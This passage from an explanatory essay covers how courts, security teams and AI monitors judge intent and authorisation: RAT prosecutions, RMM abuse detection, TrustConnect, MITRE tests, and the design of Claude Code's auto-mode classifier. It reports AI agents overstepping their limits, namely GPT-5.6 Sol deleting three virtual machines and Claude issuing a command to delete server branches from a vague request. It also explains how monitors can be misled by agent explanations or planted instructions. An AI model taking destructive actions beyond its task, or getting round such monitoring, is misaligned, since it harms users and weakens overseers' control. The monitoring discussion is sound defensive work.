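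The case for liability rests on how much customers depend on these labels. Most people can't examine a program themselves, so they pay a security company to do it. Bumatay would have let the market decide between Enigma and Malwarebytes, but the market can't be relied on to punish false warnings, because a customer who deletes a good program after one may never discover the mistake. The *Harvard Law Review* comment points out that US law protects commercial speech partly because it helps customers make informed decisions, a reason that doesn't apply to false claims.

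The 2023 ruling on wording is therefore easier to defend than the 2019 ruling on motive. A company can reduce its risk under the 2023 ruling by calling a program "malicious" only when it has good evidence, and otherwise describing what the program does. It can do much less about the 2019 ruling, because a security company that flags a competitor's product always has a commercial interest in doing so, even when the product deserves it.

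## How have courts inferred purpose from tools with lawful uses?

Criminal prosecutions usually require proof of what a program's author wanted, which civil suits over labels seldom did. Selling a remote-administration tool is legal in the United States, so a prosecutor who charges its author has to show more than what the program can do. Two American programmers, Taylor Huddleston and Colton Grubbs, had described their programs as tools for system administrators, but both received prison sentences in 2018 for helping customers break into computers.

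Huddleston's offence was aiding and abetting computer intrusions. A plea agreement in an unrelated case, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, sets out what that offence requires. The defendant must have helped with the crime knowingly and intentionally, before it was complete, and with "the knowledge and intention of helping" someone commit it. Knowing that some customers are criminals, as the makers of every popular remote-control product do, is therefore not enough.

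### NanoCore

Huddleston began writing NanoCore in late 2012 and sold it for $25. The program could record keystrokes, download stored passwords, turn on a webcam and show the user's screen. The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One* reports his account, given before he pleaded guilty, that he had hoped to sell it to schools, support firms and worried parents. Security experts who had examined NanoCore were sceptical but found nothing in its code to disprove this.

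Some of his conduct supported his defense. He told customers publicly that NanoCore did not permit illegal use, and he disabled the copies of people he caught breaking that rule. He eventually removed the functions for stealing passwords and logging keystrokes, which customers complained were the main features.

But he had launched the program on HackForums, a website with busy boards about breaking into computers. KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that he marketed it nowhere else. Huddleston had an innocent explanation for this too. He had joined HackForums years earlier and learned to program with its members' help.

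His other product, Net Seal, was harder to explain. It let software developers control who could run their programs. One of its users was Zachary Shames, who sold a keystroke logger called Limitless. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017), Net Seal helped Shames supply malware to 3,000 people, who infected 16,000 computers with it. Shames made at least a thousand payments to Huddleston, according to the indictment quoted in KrebsOnSecurity (2017).

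Huddleston pointed out that he also used Net Seal to cut off criminals. Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security firm Flashpoint, replied that it still protected his income by preventing piracy and disputed payments. Disabling a few customers' copies is weak evidence of good faith, because a seller who wanted criminal customers but feared the police might also drop the ones who boasted in public.

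Private messages were stronger evidence. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2018), Huddleston denied responsibility for his customers' crimes until prosecutors produced Skype logs showing that he had routinely helped buyers work out how to compromise computers secretly. These conversations undercut his public warnings, which had taken him little effort to post. In July 2017 he pleaded guilty and admitted that he had intended his products for malicious use. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018) reports that he was sentenced to 33 months and that customers had infected or tried to infect over 100,000 computers with NanoCore.

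### LuminosityLink

Grubbs sold LuminosityLink for $39.99 to more than 6,000 customers between 2015 and 2017. His admissions in the *Plea Agreement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky, 2018) are unusually detailed. The table compares the evidence in the two cases.

| Evidence | NanoCore | LuminosityLink |
|---|---|---|
| Where the author sold it | HackForums | A HackForums board for hacking tools, and the author's own website |
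| What the author promoted | Remote administration, with a public ban on illegal use | Remote administration, but also installation without notice, spying and evasion of anti-malware software |
| Help for customers | Advice over Skype on secret intrusions | Private advice on avoiding detection, and a support team of at least 19 volunteers |
| What the author knew | Customers used Net Seal to protect their own hacking tools | Many customers controlled computers without permission |
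| What the author admitted | Intending malicious use | Joining a conspiracy to break into computers |

LuminosityLink's features are stronger evidence of its purpose than NanoCore's are. An administrator might have a reason to view a screen or copy files remotely, and an employer might even record keystrokes. But Grubbs also promoted the ability to mine virtual currency with victims' electricity and to use their computers in denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. Neither ability has an obvious use in computer support, and few honest products would include them, so they give a high likelihood ratio even without the author's messages.

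The help Grubbs gave is more direct evidence of intent. He recommended crypters, which disguise malware so that antivirus programs miss it, and answered questions about controlling victims' computers undetected. Offering support is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary support staff also explain how to install a program on remote machines. Grubbs's help mattered because he gave it to customers who had made clear they lacked permission.

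Grubbs also hid evidence when he learned that the FBI was about to search his apartment. He asked his roommate to conceal a laptop in a car, removed the hard drives from his desktop computer, and three days after the search date moved more than 114 bitcoin to new addresses. Hiding evidence suggests that he knew he was in trouble, but a frightened person might do the same without having designed a program for crime. He also pleaded guilty to the concealment, which was a separate offence. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a sentence of 30 months.

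No jury weighed the evidence in either case. KrebsOnSecurity wrote that the court "was swayed" on whether Huddleston could be responsible for his customers' actions, but by pleading guilty he had stopped contesting the point. Defendants have strong reasons to plead guilty. Prosecutors agreed to drop seven of the ten counts against Grubbs, and one of the remaining three carried up to 20 years. The cases are a good guide to what prosecutors look for, but they set no precedent on how much of it is enough to convict. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said before Huddleston's plea that no "precise set of facts" would turn the lawful sale of such a tool into a conspiracy.

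Huddleston's lawyers later described his crime more narrowly. Cluley's *NanoCore’s author didn’t hack anyone, but he was imprisoned anyway* quotes their request for a lighter sentence, in which they said he had broken the law by marketing NanoCore on a website whose users "would likely use the programs for malicious purposes". His plea covered both expecting misuse and wanting it, but some countries' laws make the expectation alone a crime.

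### Imminent Monitor and CyberSpy

Australian police made similar allegations about Imminent Monitor, a remote access trojan that sold for about US$25. In 2019 they led an operation that shut it down, with 85 search warrants and 13 arrests in several countries. The Australian Federal Police's *The Rat Trap* acknowledged that some uses of the program were legal and that owning a licence was not a crime, although installing it on someone else's computer without consent was.

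In 2022 police charged a 24-year-old man who had allegedly created the program when he was 15. The charges included producing and supplying data "with intent to commit a computer offence", according to ACCCE (2022), a child-protection centre led by the Australian Federal Police. Police said he had advertised the program on a hacking forum and sold it to more than 14,500 people.

The police also had unusual evidence about the buyers. Of 98 people in Australia who had paid through PayPal, 14 were named as respondents on domestic violence orders, and 11 of those had bought the program while an order was active or within two years of one. The police gave no figure for the general population, but it is surely far below one in seven. This is good evidence of what many customers wanted, but it bears on the author's intent only if he knew who they were, and a payment record does not normally show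 that a buyer is subject to a court order.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, avoided having to prove criminal intent when it sued CyberSpy Software in November 2008. The Florida company sold a keystroke logger called RemoteSpy, which it advertised as "100% undetectable", and told customers how to disguise it as a harmless e-mail attachment, such as a photograph. The FTC argued that selling it this way was unfair, which in US consumer law means that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Someone who opens a fake photograph can't reasonably avoid the harm, regardless of the seller's intent.

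The 2010 settlement let CyberSpy keep selling monitoring software but barred it from giving buyers the means to disguise the program. It also required notice and consent from the computer's owner before installation, and a warning to buyers that misuse could be illegal. These terms resemble the antivirus industry's rules on consent and hiding. They changed the features and instructions that made secret use easy, which avoided the need to judge each customer's intent.

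Advertising can itself also be an offence. US wiretapping law forbids advertising a device in a way that promotes the secret interception of communications, even if the device has other uses. In January 2026 Bryan Fleming, who ran the surveillance company pcTattletale, admitted making, selling and advertising spyware for unlawful uses. TechCrunch's *Convicted spyware maker Bryan Fleming avoids jail at sentencing* (2026) reports a sentence of time served and a $5,000 fine.

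### Design, likelihood and intent

Legislators who want to ban hacking tools face the same difficulty as antivirus companies. A ban on everything that could help an intruder would also cover the programs that security staff use to test their own networks. Three laws deal with this in different ways.

| Law | What must be true of the tool | What must be true of the accused |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Someone designed or adapted it primarily for computer crime | Intended it for use in such a crime |
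| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A(1) | No special design | Made, adapted, supplied or offered it, intending it for use in computer crime |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A(2) | No special design | Supplied or offered it, believing such use was likely |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Its purpose is computer crime | Was preparing such a crime |

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty, commits its members to punish computer crime. Its drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought this would make prosecutions almost impossible. They also rejected a test of intent alone. Their compromise requires both a criminal design and a criminal intent, and it expressly protects authorised testing. NanoCore might not have met the first requirement, since experts could not tell from the code that its author had designed it for crime.

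British law is stricter for suppliers. Under section 3A(2), a seller is guilty if he believes that the buyer will probably use the program to commit a crime, even if he doesn't want that to happen. The concession Huddleston's lawyers made about HackForums comes close to meeting this test, provided he realised at the time what its users were likely to do.

The word "likely" is hard to apply to a popular program. Suppose a company has a million customers and 1% of them are intruders. The company can be almost certain that someone will use its program in a crime, yet any one copy has a 99% chance of going to an honest customer. If the first probability counted, selling any successful administration tool would be a crime. Guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales avoids that result by having them consider whether a tool has wide legitimate use, a substantial number of installations and ordinary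 commercial sales channels. This protects established products better than new ones, which have no record of honest use.

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code worried security professionals because it refers to programs "whose purpose" is a computer crime, and a program has only the purposes people give it. A security company's manager, an academic and a computer user challenged it. In May 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear their complaints because, on its reading of the law, they faced no real risk of prosecution. The court held that the section covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention that people use it for crime, not merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. Outward signs must also show that intention, either in the program itself or in the way its maker sells and advertises it.

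Requiring outward signs of purpose protects developers from guesses about their private thoughts. It also makes the law easier to evade, because a careful seller can advertise only lawful uses while helping criminals in private. Huddleston's public warnings could have helped him do this, although selling only on HackForums would have counted against him. The court added that people who obtain real malware for authorised security tests are not preparing a crime, so having the same file can be a crime for one person but not for another.

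### Van Buren and the misuse of legitimate access

These laws all deal with tools, but *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a person who misused access he was allowed to have. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, could search a state database of licence plates for his work. An acquaintance who was cooperating with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a woman's plate, supposedly to find out whether she was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login, although police policy forbade searches for private purposes.

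Prosecutors charged Van Buren under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It punishes anyone who obtains information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or who "exceeds authorized access". The second phrase means using permitted access to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". Both sides agreed that Van Buren was allowed to use the computer and had used it for a forbidden purpose, but they disputed whether that purpose meant he had exceeded his authorized access.

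The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that it did not. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, gave several reasons:

- **The word "so".** It refers back to the method the law has just described, which is using a computer one may access. A person who may open folder Y but not folder X breaks the law by taking files from X. Taking files from Y does not break it, even for a forbidden reason.
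- **Consistency.** An outsider either may enter a computer or may not. The majority thought the rule for insiders should work in the same way, as a gate that is either up or down for each part of the system.
- **The consequences.** If purpose counted, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy could be a criminal. So might someone who embellished an online dating profile against a website's terms.

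Justice Thomas, in dissent, argued that whether a person is "entitled" to something ordinarily depends on the circumstances. A valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride, although the keys work equally well for both. Van Buren was likewise entitled to the plate record only when he needed it for police work. Thomas also thought judges had no authority to rewrite a law just because they were uncomfortable with how many people it covered.

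The dissent describes permission as most people understand it, and an employer who discovered such a search would hardly care that the login was valid. But the majority's result is easier to defend for a criminal law, because the dissent's reading would let private companies create crimes by changing their computer policies. The majority did not decide whether a gate must be technical, such as a password, or could also be a written rule that closes part of a system.

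A monitor could apply the majority's test in a fraction of a second by checking an account's permissions. But the test would miss a great deal with AI agents, because users often give them far wider access than a task requires. GPT-5.6 Sol had working access to the three virtual machines it wrongly deleted, so the deletions were allowed if permission depends only on which machines an account can reach, but not if it depends on the task, as in Thomas's view.

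### A court has months, a monitor has seconds

The evidence against Huddleston and Grubbs took a long time to collect. FBI agents searched Huddleston's house in December 2016, he pleaded guilty the following July, and the judge sentenced him seven months later. Australian police first received information about Imminent Monitor in 2017 and brought charges in 2022. Investigators could seize computers, read old messages and question witnesses, and defendants could respond through lawyers.

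A monitor may have only seconds to decide, based on whatever it can read at once. It can't search a user's private messages for proof that a polite request for "remote support software" came from a stalker. It also doesn't usually see thousands of sales by the same person, which made an innocent explanation much harder to believe in these prosecutions.

Blocking a command also requires far less proof than convicting a person, because a mistaken block does far less harm than a wrongful imprisonment. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the formula B / (B + H) gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. With a $50 delay and $1,000,000 of possible damage, the threshold for blocking was about 0.005%.

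Courts also act on weaker evidence when they must act quickly and can reverse the decision later. In November 2008, within days of the FTC's complaint, a federal judge temporarily stopped CyberSpy from selling RemoteSpy. The company and the FTC then had more than a year and a half to argue over the permanent terms.

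## How do defenders recognise misuse of remote-management software today?

Security teams have to decide much faster than a court, so they rely on facts they can look up, such as who installed a program and which account controls it. They need these facts most for remote monitoring and management (RMM) software, commercial programs that IT staff use to control computers remotely. An intruder who gets one of these programs onto a company's computer has little need for a remote access trojan.

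Huntress' *RMM Abuse Is Up 277%* explains why intruders use remote-management (RMM) software. The software's maker has already signed the program and set up the servers it connects to, so the intruder has nothing to build or maintain. The activity also looks like routine support. A company that already runs one RMM program may not notice another, and employees are used to technicians asking to connect. It often takes less effort to persuade someone in finance that IT needs to fix their computer than to find a flaw in the company's defences. Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q3 2026*, from a team that investigates break-ins, reports that intruders impersonated IT help desks over the phone.

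### How common is the abuse?

Huntress (2026) reported that abuse of RMM software rose by 277% in 2025 and accounted for 24% of the incidents it observed. Channel Dive put the share at 7% in 2024. Huntress also reported that the use of traditional hacking tools fell by 53% in 2025 and the use of remote access trojans by 20%. Its data came from more than four million computers and other devices at over 230,000 customer organisations.

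Growth in Huntress's customer base can't by itself explain a rise in the share. But Huntress may have become better at spotting this kind of abuse, and it also sells a product for controlling RMM software. Huntress has since said that its Tactical Response team sees the tactic in almost 40% of the incidents the team investigates. That figure isn't comparable with the 24%, because the team handles only some of Huntress's incidents.

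Other investigators report the same tactic. Blackpoint Cyber's *2026 Annual Threat Report* says that intruders in 2025 turned from custom malware to tools that organisations already trusted. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q2 2026* describes ransomware operators using Zoho Assist, a commercial support product, and a tampered copy of MeshAgent, another remote-management program.

None of these figures gives the probability that a particular copy of an RMM program is hostile, because that also depends on how many harmless copies are in use.

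### Does the program belong there?

Huntress points out that approved and rogue installations use the same installer, put the program in the same place, and may both connect to the maker's servers. A program launched from an e-mail looks suspicious, but the company's own help desk may e-mail support links all day. Huntress therefore thinks defenders should ask, "Should this RMM be here?" The organisation can answer much of this question about authorisation in advance by listing the tools it uses and the machines that may run them.

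Microsoft recommends enforcing a list of approved remote-management tools with Windows features that block unapproved ones. An administrator can base a rule on a publisher's digital signature, so that it covers every program from that publisher. But if an intruder uses the same product as the company, a rule that allows the company's copy also allows the intruder's. The list therefore needs to specify the account or server as well as the product.

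Each copy of a remote-management program has to connect to somebody's account or server. Microsoft found that copies of ScreenConnect, a popular program of this kind, stored the address of the server that controlled them, which a company can compare with its own server's address. This is probably the most useful single check, because it directly concerns who can take over the computer. It fails if an intruder has stolen a technician's login, since the program will then connect to the right account.

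Defenders can also recognise a rogue copy by how it arrived. In phishing campaigns that Microsoft investigated in February 2026, attackers disguised the files as installers for Teams, Zoom and Adobe Reader. A help desk might send an employee a link to support software, but it has no good reason to disguise that software as Adobe Reader.

Microsoft also noticed that the ScreenConnect installers in these campaigns were unsigned and that the programs they installed had revoked signatures. The missing signatures are weak evidence of misuse, because Microsoft says installers for the self-hosted version are unsigned by default. The revoked signatures are stronger evidence, although an honest company that had neglected its updates might have them too.

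Who installed the program matters less than Kaspersky once assumed, since an employee may install it for someone posing as the help desk. Knowing who installed it still helps limit the damage. Microsoft advises resetting the password of any account that installed an unapproved tool, and says further investigation may be needed if a system-level account installed it, presumably because the intruder must already have had extensive access.

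Later events can settle doubtful cases. In the campaigns Microsoft studied, the intruders added ScreenConnect, Tactical RMM and MeshAgent to the same network to keep their access if someone removed one. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q4 2025* also describes a ransomware attack that used several RMM programs. A company changing suppliers might briefly have two, but it would have a record of the change.

Such evidence can take months to appear. In one of Huntress's cases, a user clicked a deceptive link in February and installed ScreenConnect, but the intruder did not sign in until July. The intruder then got into the user's browser, created inbox rules and sent spam from the user's e-mail account, which set off an alert. Checking installed programs against an approved list could have found ScreenConnect five months earlier.

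### The same program on two computers

Suppose that two computers in a company have identical copies of an RMM program, both with the maker's valid signature.

| Question | Warehouse computer | Finance computer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company use this product? | Yes | Yes |
| Whose account controls the copy? | The IT department's | One that IT doesn't recognise |
| How did it arrive? | Through the company's software-distribution system | From a link in an e-mail |
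| Who installed it? | A technician, with a support ticket | The employee who opened the e-mail |
| What followed? | A short support session | Nothing for three weeks |

Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 copies in the company is rogue. Unfamiliar accounts control 99% of the rogue copies and 2% of the legitimate ones. That 2% belongs to outside suppliers who maintain particular machines. The IT department's account controls the warehouse copy, which lowers the chance that it is rogue to about 1 in 98,000. An unfamiliar account controls the finance copy, which raises its chance of being rogue to about 5%.

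The IT department's copies can no longer explain the one on the finance computer, so the right comparison is between rogue copies and suppliers' copies. If 80% of rogue copies and half of suppliers' copies arrive through e-mailed links, the link multiplies the odds that this copy is rogue by 1.6, which raises the probability to about 7%. If only 10% of all legitimate copies arrive that way, comparing rogue copies with all legitimate copies would wrongly multiply the odds by 8 and give a probability of 28%. The three quiet weeks hardly lower the probability, because intruders sometimes wait for months.

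The finance copy is therefore probably legitimate, but a 7% chance that an intruder has full control of a finance computer is too high to ignore. The IT department should cut off the remote access, then ask the employee and the suppliers whose account it is. If a supplier confirms the account is theirs, IT can add it to the list.

Accepting the remote-management software installed at the warehouse means only that it may stay there. If someone uses it at three in the morning to copy the customer database, the company still has to find out who did it and whether they had permission.

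### TrustConnect

In January 2026 criminals began distributing a program called TrustConnect Agent, which had a business website, documentation and a valid digital signature. Proofpoint's *(Don't) TrustConnect* says the security company first mistook it for another legitimate remote-management program that intruders were abusing. Further investigation showed that it was a remote access trojan, which its maker rented to other criminals for $300 a month in cryptocurrency.

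The maker registered the website's address on 12 January. The site listed invented customer statistics, and Proofpoint suspects that a language model wrote it. The maker used the site as a front to obtain an Extended Validation certificate, a code-signing certificate that costs thousands of dollars and requires extra checks on the buyer. The certificate named TrustConnect Software PTY LTD, supposedly a South African company, and was valid from 27 January. Proofpoint confirmed that criminals were distributing TrustConnect that day.

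Proofpoint does not single out one finding that changed its view, but several pieces of evidence pointed the same way:

- The "business website" was also the customers' login page and the server that controlled infected computers. It offered a free trial, then demanded payment.
- The service produced ready-made installers that imitated Zoom, Microsoft Teams, Adobe Reader and other familiar names.
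- A notice told customers to send the file to "targets" from their own web addresses to avoid browser warnings.
- A hidden page for the service's administrator labeled the controlled computers "Victims".

The label "Victims" is the most direct evidence of what the maker wanted, but Proofpoint could find it only by examining the service behind the program. The imitation installers are nearly as convincing, because a legitimate vendor would want customers to recognise its product. Other features were ambiguous. TrustConnect could hide the operator's activity from the person at the computer, but so could NetBus Pro and Microsoft's own management software. TrustConnect also kept a log of the operator's actions that customers apparently couldn't erase, a feature an honest employer would want.

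One sender distributed TrustConnect, ScreenConnect and LogMeIn Resolve within four days, which was also suspicious. This shows what the sender was doing, but it could not have shown that TrustConnect was malware, since the other two programs are legitimate.

The certificate was genuine, but it showed only that someone had passed the issuer's checks under that company name, not what the software was for. Its price was also a weak deterrent, since ten monthly subscriptions would pay for a $3,000 certificate. The website's age was more informative. A company whose web address is two weeks old is unlikely to have many satisfied customers, though an honest start-up would also have a new address.

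Proofpoint and other researchers had the certificate revoked on 6 February. But the revocation was not backdated, so files signed earlier remained valid and existing customers could keep distributing them. Proofpoint and its partners disrupted the control server on 17 February. By then the maker was testing a successor called DocConnect.

The signature became more useful to defenders once they knew who was behind it. Microsoft published a search that companies could run to find every file signed in TrustConnect's name, and Microsoft's products can block a chosen certificate. A signature is therefore better evidence that files come from the same publisher than that the publisher is honest.

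A company that enforced a list of approved tools did not have to wait for Proofpoint's investigation. TrustConnect would not have been on the list, so the company would have blocked it whether it was a trojan or a legitimate product being misused. The drawback is that this approach also blocks honest new vendors' products until somebody approves them.

### Can security products tell attack from administration?

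MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, tests security products by imitating the methods of known criminal and state-backed groups. In its 2024 round, it added harmless activity to see which products would wrongly report or block it. Palo Alto Networks, one of the 19 participating companies, reports in *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) that there were 20 harmless activities in the detection phase and 30 in the protection phase. According to *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, by the research firm Forrester, MITRE generated some of the harmless activity with AppleScript, a tool for automating tasks on Apple computers. Forrester adds that products shouldn't block certain actions in isolation, such as compressing files and sending them elsewhere.

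In CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*, William Booth, who managed the evaluations, said that some products detected 100% of the attack activity but had a false positive rate of 90%. An alert from such a product is only about 1.1 times as likely when activity is malicious as when it is harmless, so it is almost worthless as evidence. A company could still advertise only the detection rate and call the result perfect.

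Even a product that passed all 20 harmless checks might raise too many false alarms in use. If its true false positive rate on such activities were 10%, it would have about a 12% chance of passing them all. Axelsson's example required a rate near 1 in 100,000, which no test with 20 or 30 checks can establish. MITRE may also have chosen harmless activities that are harder to classify than most office work, so its rates don't translate directly into alerts per day.

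The 2025 round of MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations had 11 participants. MITRE (2025) says it changed the detection test to favour alerts that give security staff useful context. One of the seven planned protection tests consisted entirely of harmless activity, and Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. Cybereason still advertised "100% accuracy with zero false positives". The claim may refer only to the detection tests, but a customer could easily miss that.

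MITRE dropped another protection test, in which an intruder altered the trust between identity providers, the services that confirm who a user is to other systems. Forrester says that the malicious actions were too difficult to distinguish from legitimate administration. MITRE had designed the attack and knew which actions were hostile, so presumably a product monitoring those actions had too little information to tell them apart from legitimate ones.

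The detection tests included a similar overlap. *Game of clones*, by Thompson and McIntyre, describes the round from the point of view of Sophos, one of the participants. The imitation intruder ran commands to learn about the network, and legitimate administrators ran several of the same commands elsewhere in the test. Sophos thought the intruder's commands deserved investigation because the user had connected remotely from an outside address and some of the commands were rare on that computer. Both facts could also be true of an administrator working from home on an unfamiliar machine, so they justify an investigation but don't prove an intrusion.

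Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that the number of companies taking part in MITRE's tests fell from 30 in 2023 to 11 in 2025, and that Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round. Some companies have joined a new programme run by the British testing firm SE Labs, which expects to publish results in January 2027.

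A smaller independent test in March 2026 shows the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) tested Bitdefender's product with a 14-step attack and five harmless administrative tasks. The product raised alerts at 11 of the attack steps, but it also flagged a simple script for checking an internet connection as a potential network breach. One alert wrongly reported that the script had changed which programs start automatically.

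In AV-Comparatives' tests, G Data's product raised alerts at only 5 of the 14 attack steps and on none of the five harmless tasks. Sangfor's product raised alerts at 4 attack steps and also had no false alarms. Both products logged most of the attack steps they did not report, so an analyst searching the logs could have found them. With only five harmless tasks, the difference between one false alarm and none could easily be chance. The pass mark was also generous, since a product could raise alerts on three of the five harmless tasks and still be certified. AV-Comparatives publishes reports only on products that pass.

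### Teaching a classifier what harmless commands look like

Classifiers can raise false alarms when developers train them on too narrow a range of harmless commands. Common, simple commands are easier to collect and label than rare, complicated ones, so a classifier may learn to treat any elaborate command as an attack. Gelman and Bergeron, in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA '25*, tried to correct this by searching for unusual commands that were harmless.

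Gelman and Bergeron used records from Sophos's customers for January 2025, which contained about 50 million unique commands a day. They used three statistical methods to pick out unusual commands, then removed near-duplicates. OpenAI's o3-mini model labeled each remaining command malicious or harmless. Human experts checked a week of these labels and found that almost all the "harmless" ones were correct. Gelman and Bergeron added the commands labeled harmless to the classifier's training data. They also tried a cheaper version of this process that started from a sample of 4 million commands a day.

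They tested the method on two sets of training data. One used labels from simple text-matching rules, while the other combined such rules with customer records, past investigations and tests of suspicious files. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen malicious command above a randomly chosen harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

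| Training data | AUC on commands from incident investigations | AUC on commands from the following three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Combined sources | 0.6138 | 0.9979 |
| Combined sources, plus harmless commands from the full records | 0.8935 | 0.9990 |
| Combined sources, plus harmless commands from the sample | 0.8063 | 0.9988 |
| Rules only | 0.7072 | 0.9988 |
| Rules, plus harmless commands from the full records | 0.7689 | 0.9990 |
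| Rules, plus harmless commands from the sample | 0.7077 | 0.9995 |

All six classifiers scored almost perfectly on the commands from the following three weeks, but their results differed widely on the harder test, which experts labeled. The classifier trained on the combined sources did little better than guessing until Gelman and Bergeron added the unusual harmless commands to its training data. The classifier trained on rules improved less, and hardly at all with the cheaper version. Varied harmless examples can help a great deal, but how much depends on the rest of the training data.

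The experts' check of the labels could have missed some errors. If the experts judged a command mainly by its text, as o3-mini did, they and the model could both have called an intruder's ordinary-looking command harmless.

Gelman and Bergeron say their method significantly reduced false positives, but the AUC doesn't show how many would remain in practice. It averages performance over every possible alert threshold, including many that would overwhelm the security team. At 50 million commands a day, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 50,000 false alarms daily.

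## How do AI monitors check whether an agent's action was authorised, and how often are they right?

An AI monitor can read the user's request as well as the agent's commands, and compare the two. A classifier that reads only commands can learn which ones intruders tend to run, but it can't check whether anyone asked for them. The best-documented example of AI monitoring is auto mode, which Anthropic released for Claude Code in March 2026. Until then, users had to approve each command or file change unless they had turned the prompts off. In auto mode, a second language model makes most of these decisions. By 12 November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

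### How auto mode decides

Each tool call passes through a series of checks until one of them settles the matter:

1. **Fixed rules.** A user or company can list actions that Claude Code must always refuse or always ask about. Anthropic applies these rules before the model reviews anything.
2. **Safe tools.** Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review. So do actions covered by a narrow permission from the user, such as running a code formatter.
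3. **Edits inside the project.** The agent may change files in the project folder without review, because version control keeps the old copies and the user can inspect the changes later.
4. **Fast filter.** A model reads everything else, including shell commands and web requests, and gives a one-word answer on whether to block. Its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
5. **Reasoning stage.** If the filter's answer is to block, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

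Auto mode ignores permissions that would let the agent run any program. Many users had granted such permissions to avoid constant approval prompts, and if auto mode had left them in force, the classifier would not have checked the most dangerous commands.

In the reasoning stage, the model compares the action with a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. Anthropic supplies more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The exceptions are narrow. One, for example, allows the agent to install packages that the project already lists. At first the model treats only the repository in which the session started as trusted, so a company has to specify which other storage and services are its own.

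When the classifier checks the user's request, it applies Anthropic's rule that whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised, even if the action is related to the user's goal. It treats "Can we fix this?" as a question that authorises nothing. A clear request can override most of the block rules, but by August Anthropic had added a category that no request can override, which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

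When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get round the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to only one retry. This makes B, the harm from a mistaken block, very small in the blocking rule p > B / (B + H), so the classifier can reasonably block on much weaker evidence than if every block stopped the work.

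### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one, such as a claim that the agent created the files it is about to delete, could mislead the classifier. It also removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, because attackers plant instructions in them. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

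These omissions deprive the classifier of useful evidence. If the agent cancels "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's own jobs or made it up. It also can't use the agent's reasoning as evidence, even when the agent has written that it is about to break a rule. Anthropic accepts both limitations and suggests monitoring the chain of thought separately.

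Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on a set of real overeager actions when it also received the agent's explanations and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore needs the user's messages to approve any risky action.

An agent can also pass part of its task to a second agent. The first agent's instructions look like user messages in the second agent's transcript, so everything in them would appear authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions when the first agent gives them, while the real user's request is still available for comparison. It reviews the second agent's actions again before the results go back to the first agent.

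By August, Anthropic had also started to give the classifier some facts about the agent's environment. Before a push, these include whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, they include which changes the user has not yet saved to the project's history. This is a sensible way to recover some of the lost information without showing the classifier the agent's commentary.

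### "Clean up old branches"

Programmers often keep several versions of a project, called branches, both on their own computers and on a shared server. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

Auto mode should let Claude list the branches, because listing them changes nothing. The deletion is a shell command, so it goes to the fast filter, which would probably flag it. In the reasoning stage, it matches a default rule against deleting branches on a server, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. None of the exceptions applies, so the decision depends on whether the user's request authorised the deletion. The user wanted fewer branches, but may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and did not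 say which ones to delete. Since the deletion could also be irreversible, Anthropic says that auto mode would block it. Claude could then show the user the list and ask which branches to delete. If the user named three branches on the server, deleting those three would be authorised.

The classifier never reads the list of branches, so it would make the same decision even if every branch belonged to the user and had been obsolete for years. A human colleague would have checked the list and might have gone ahead.

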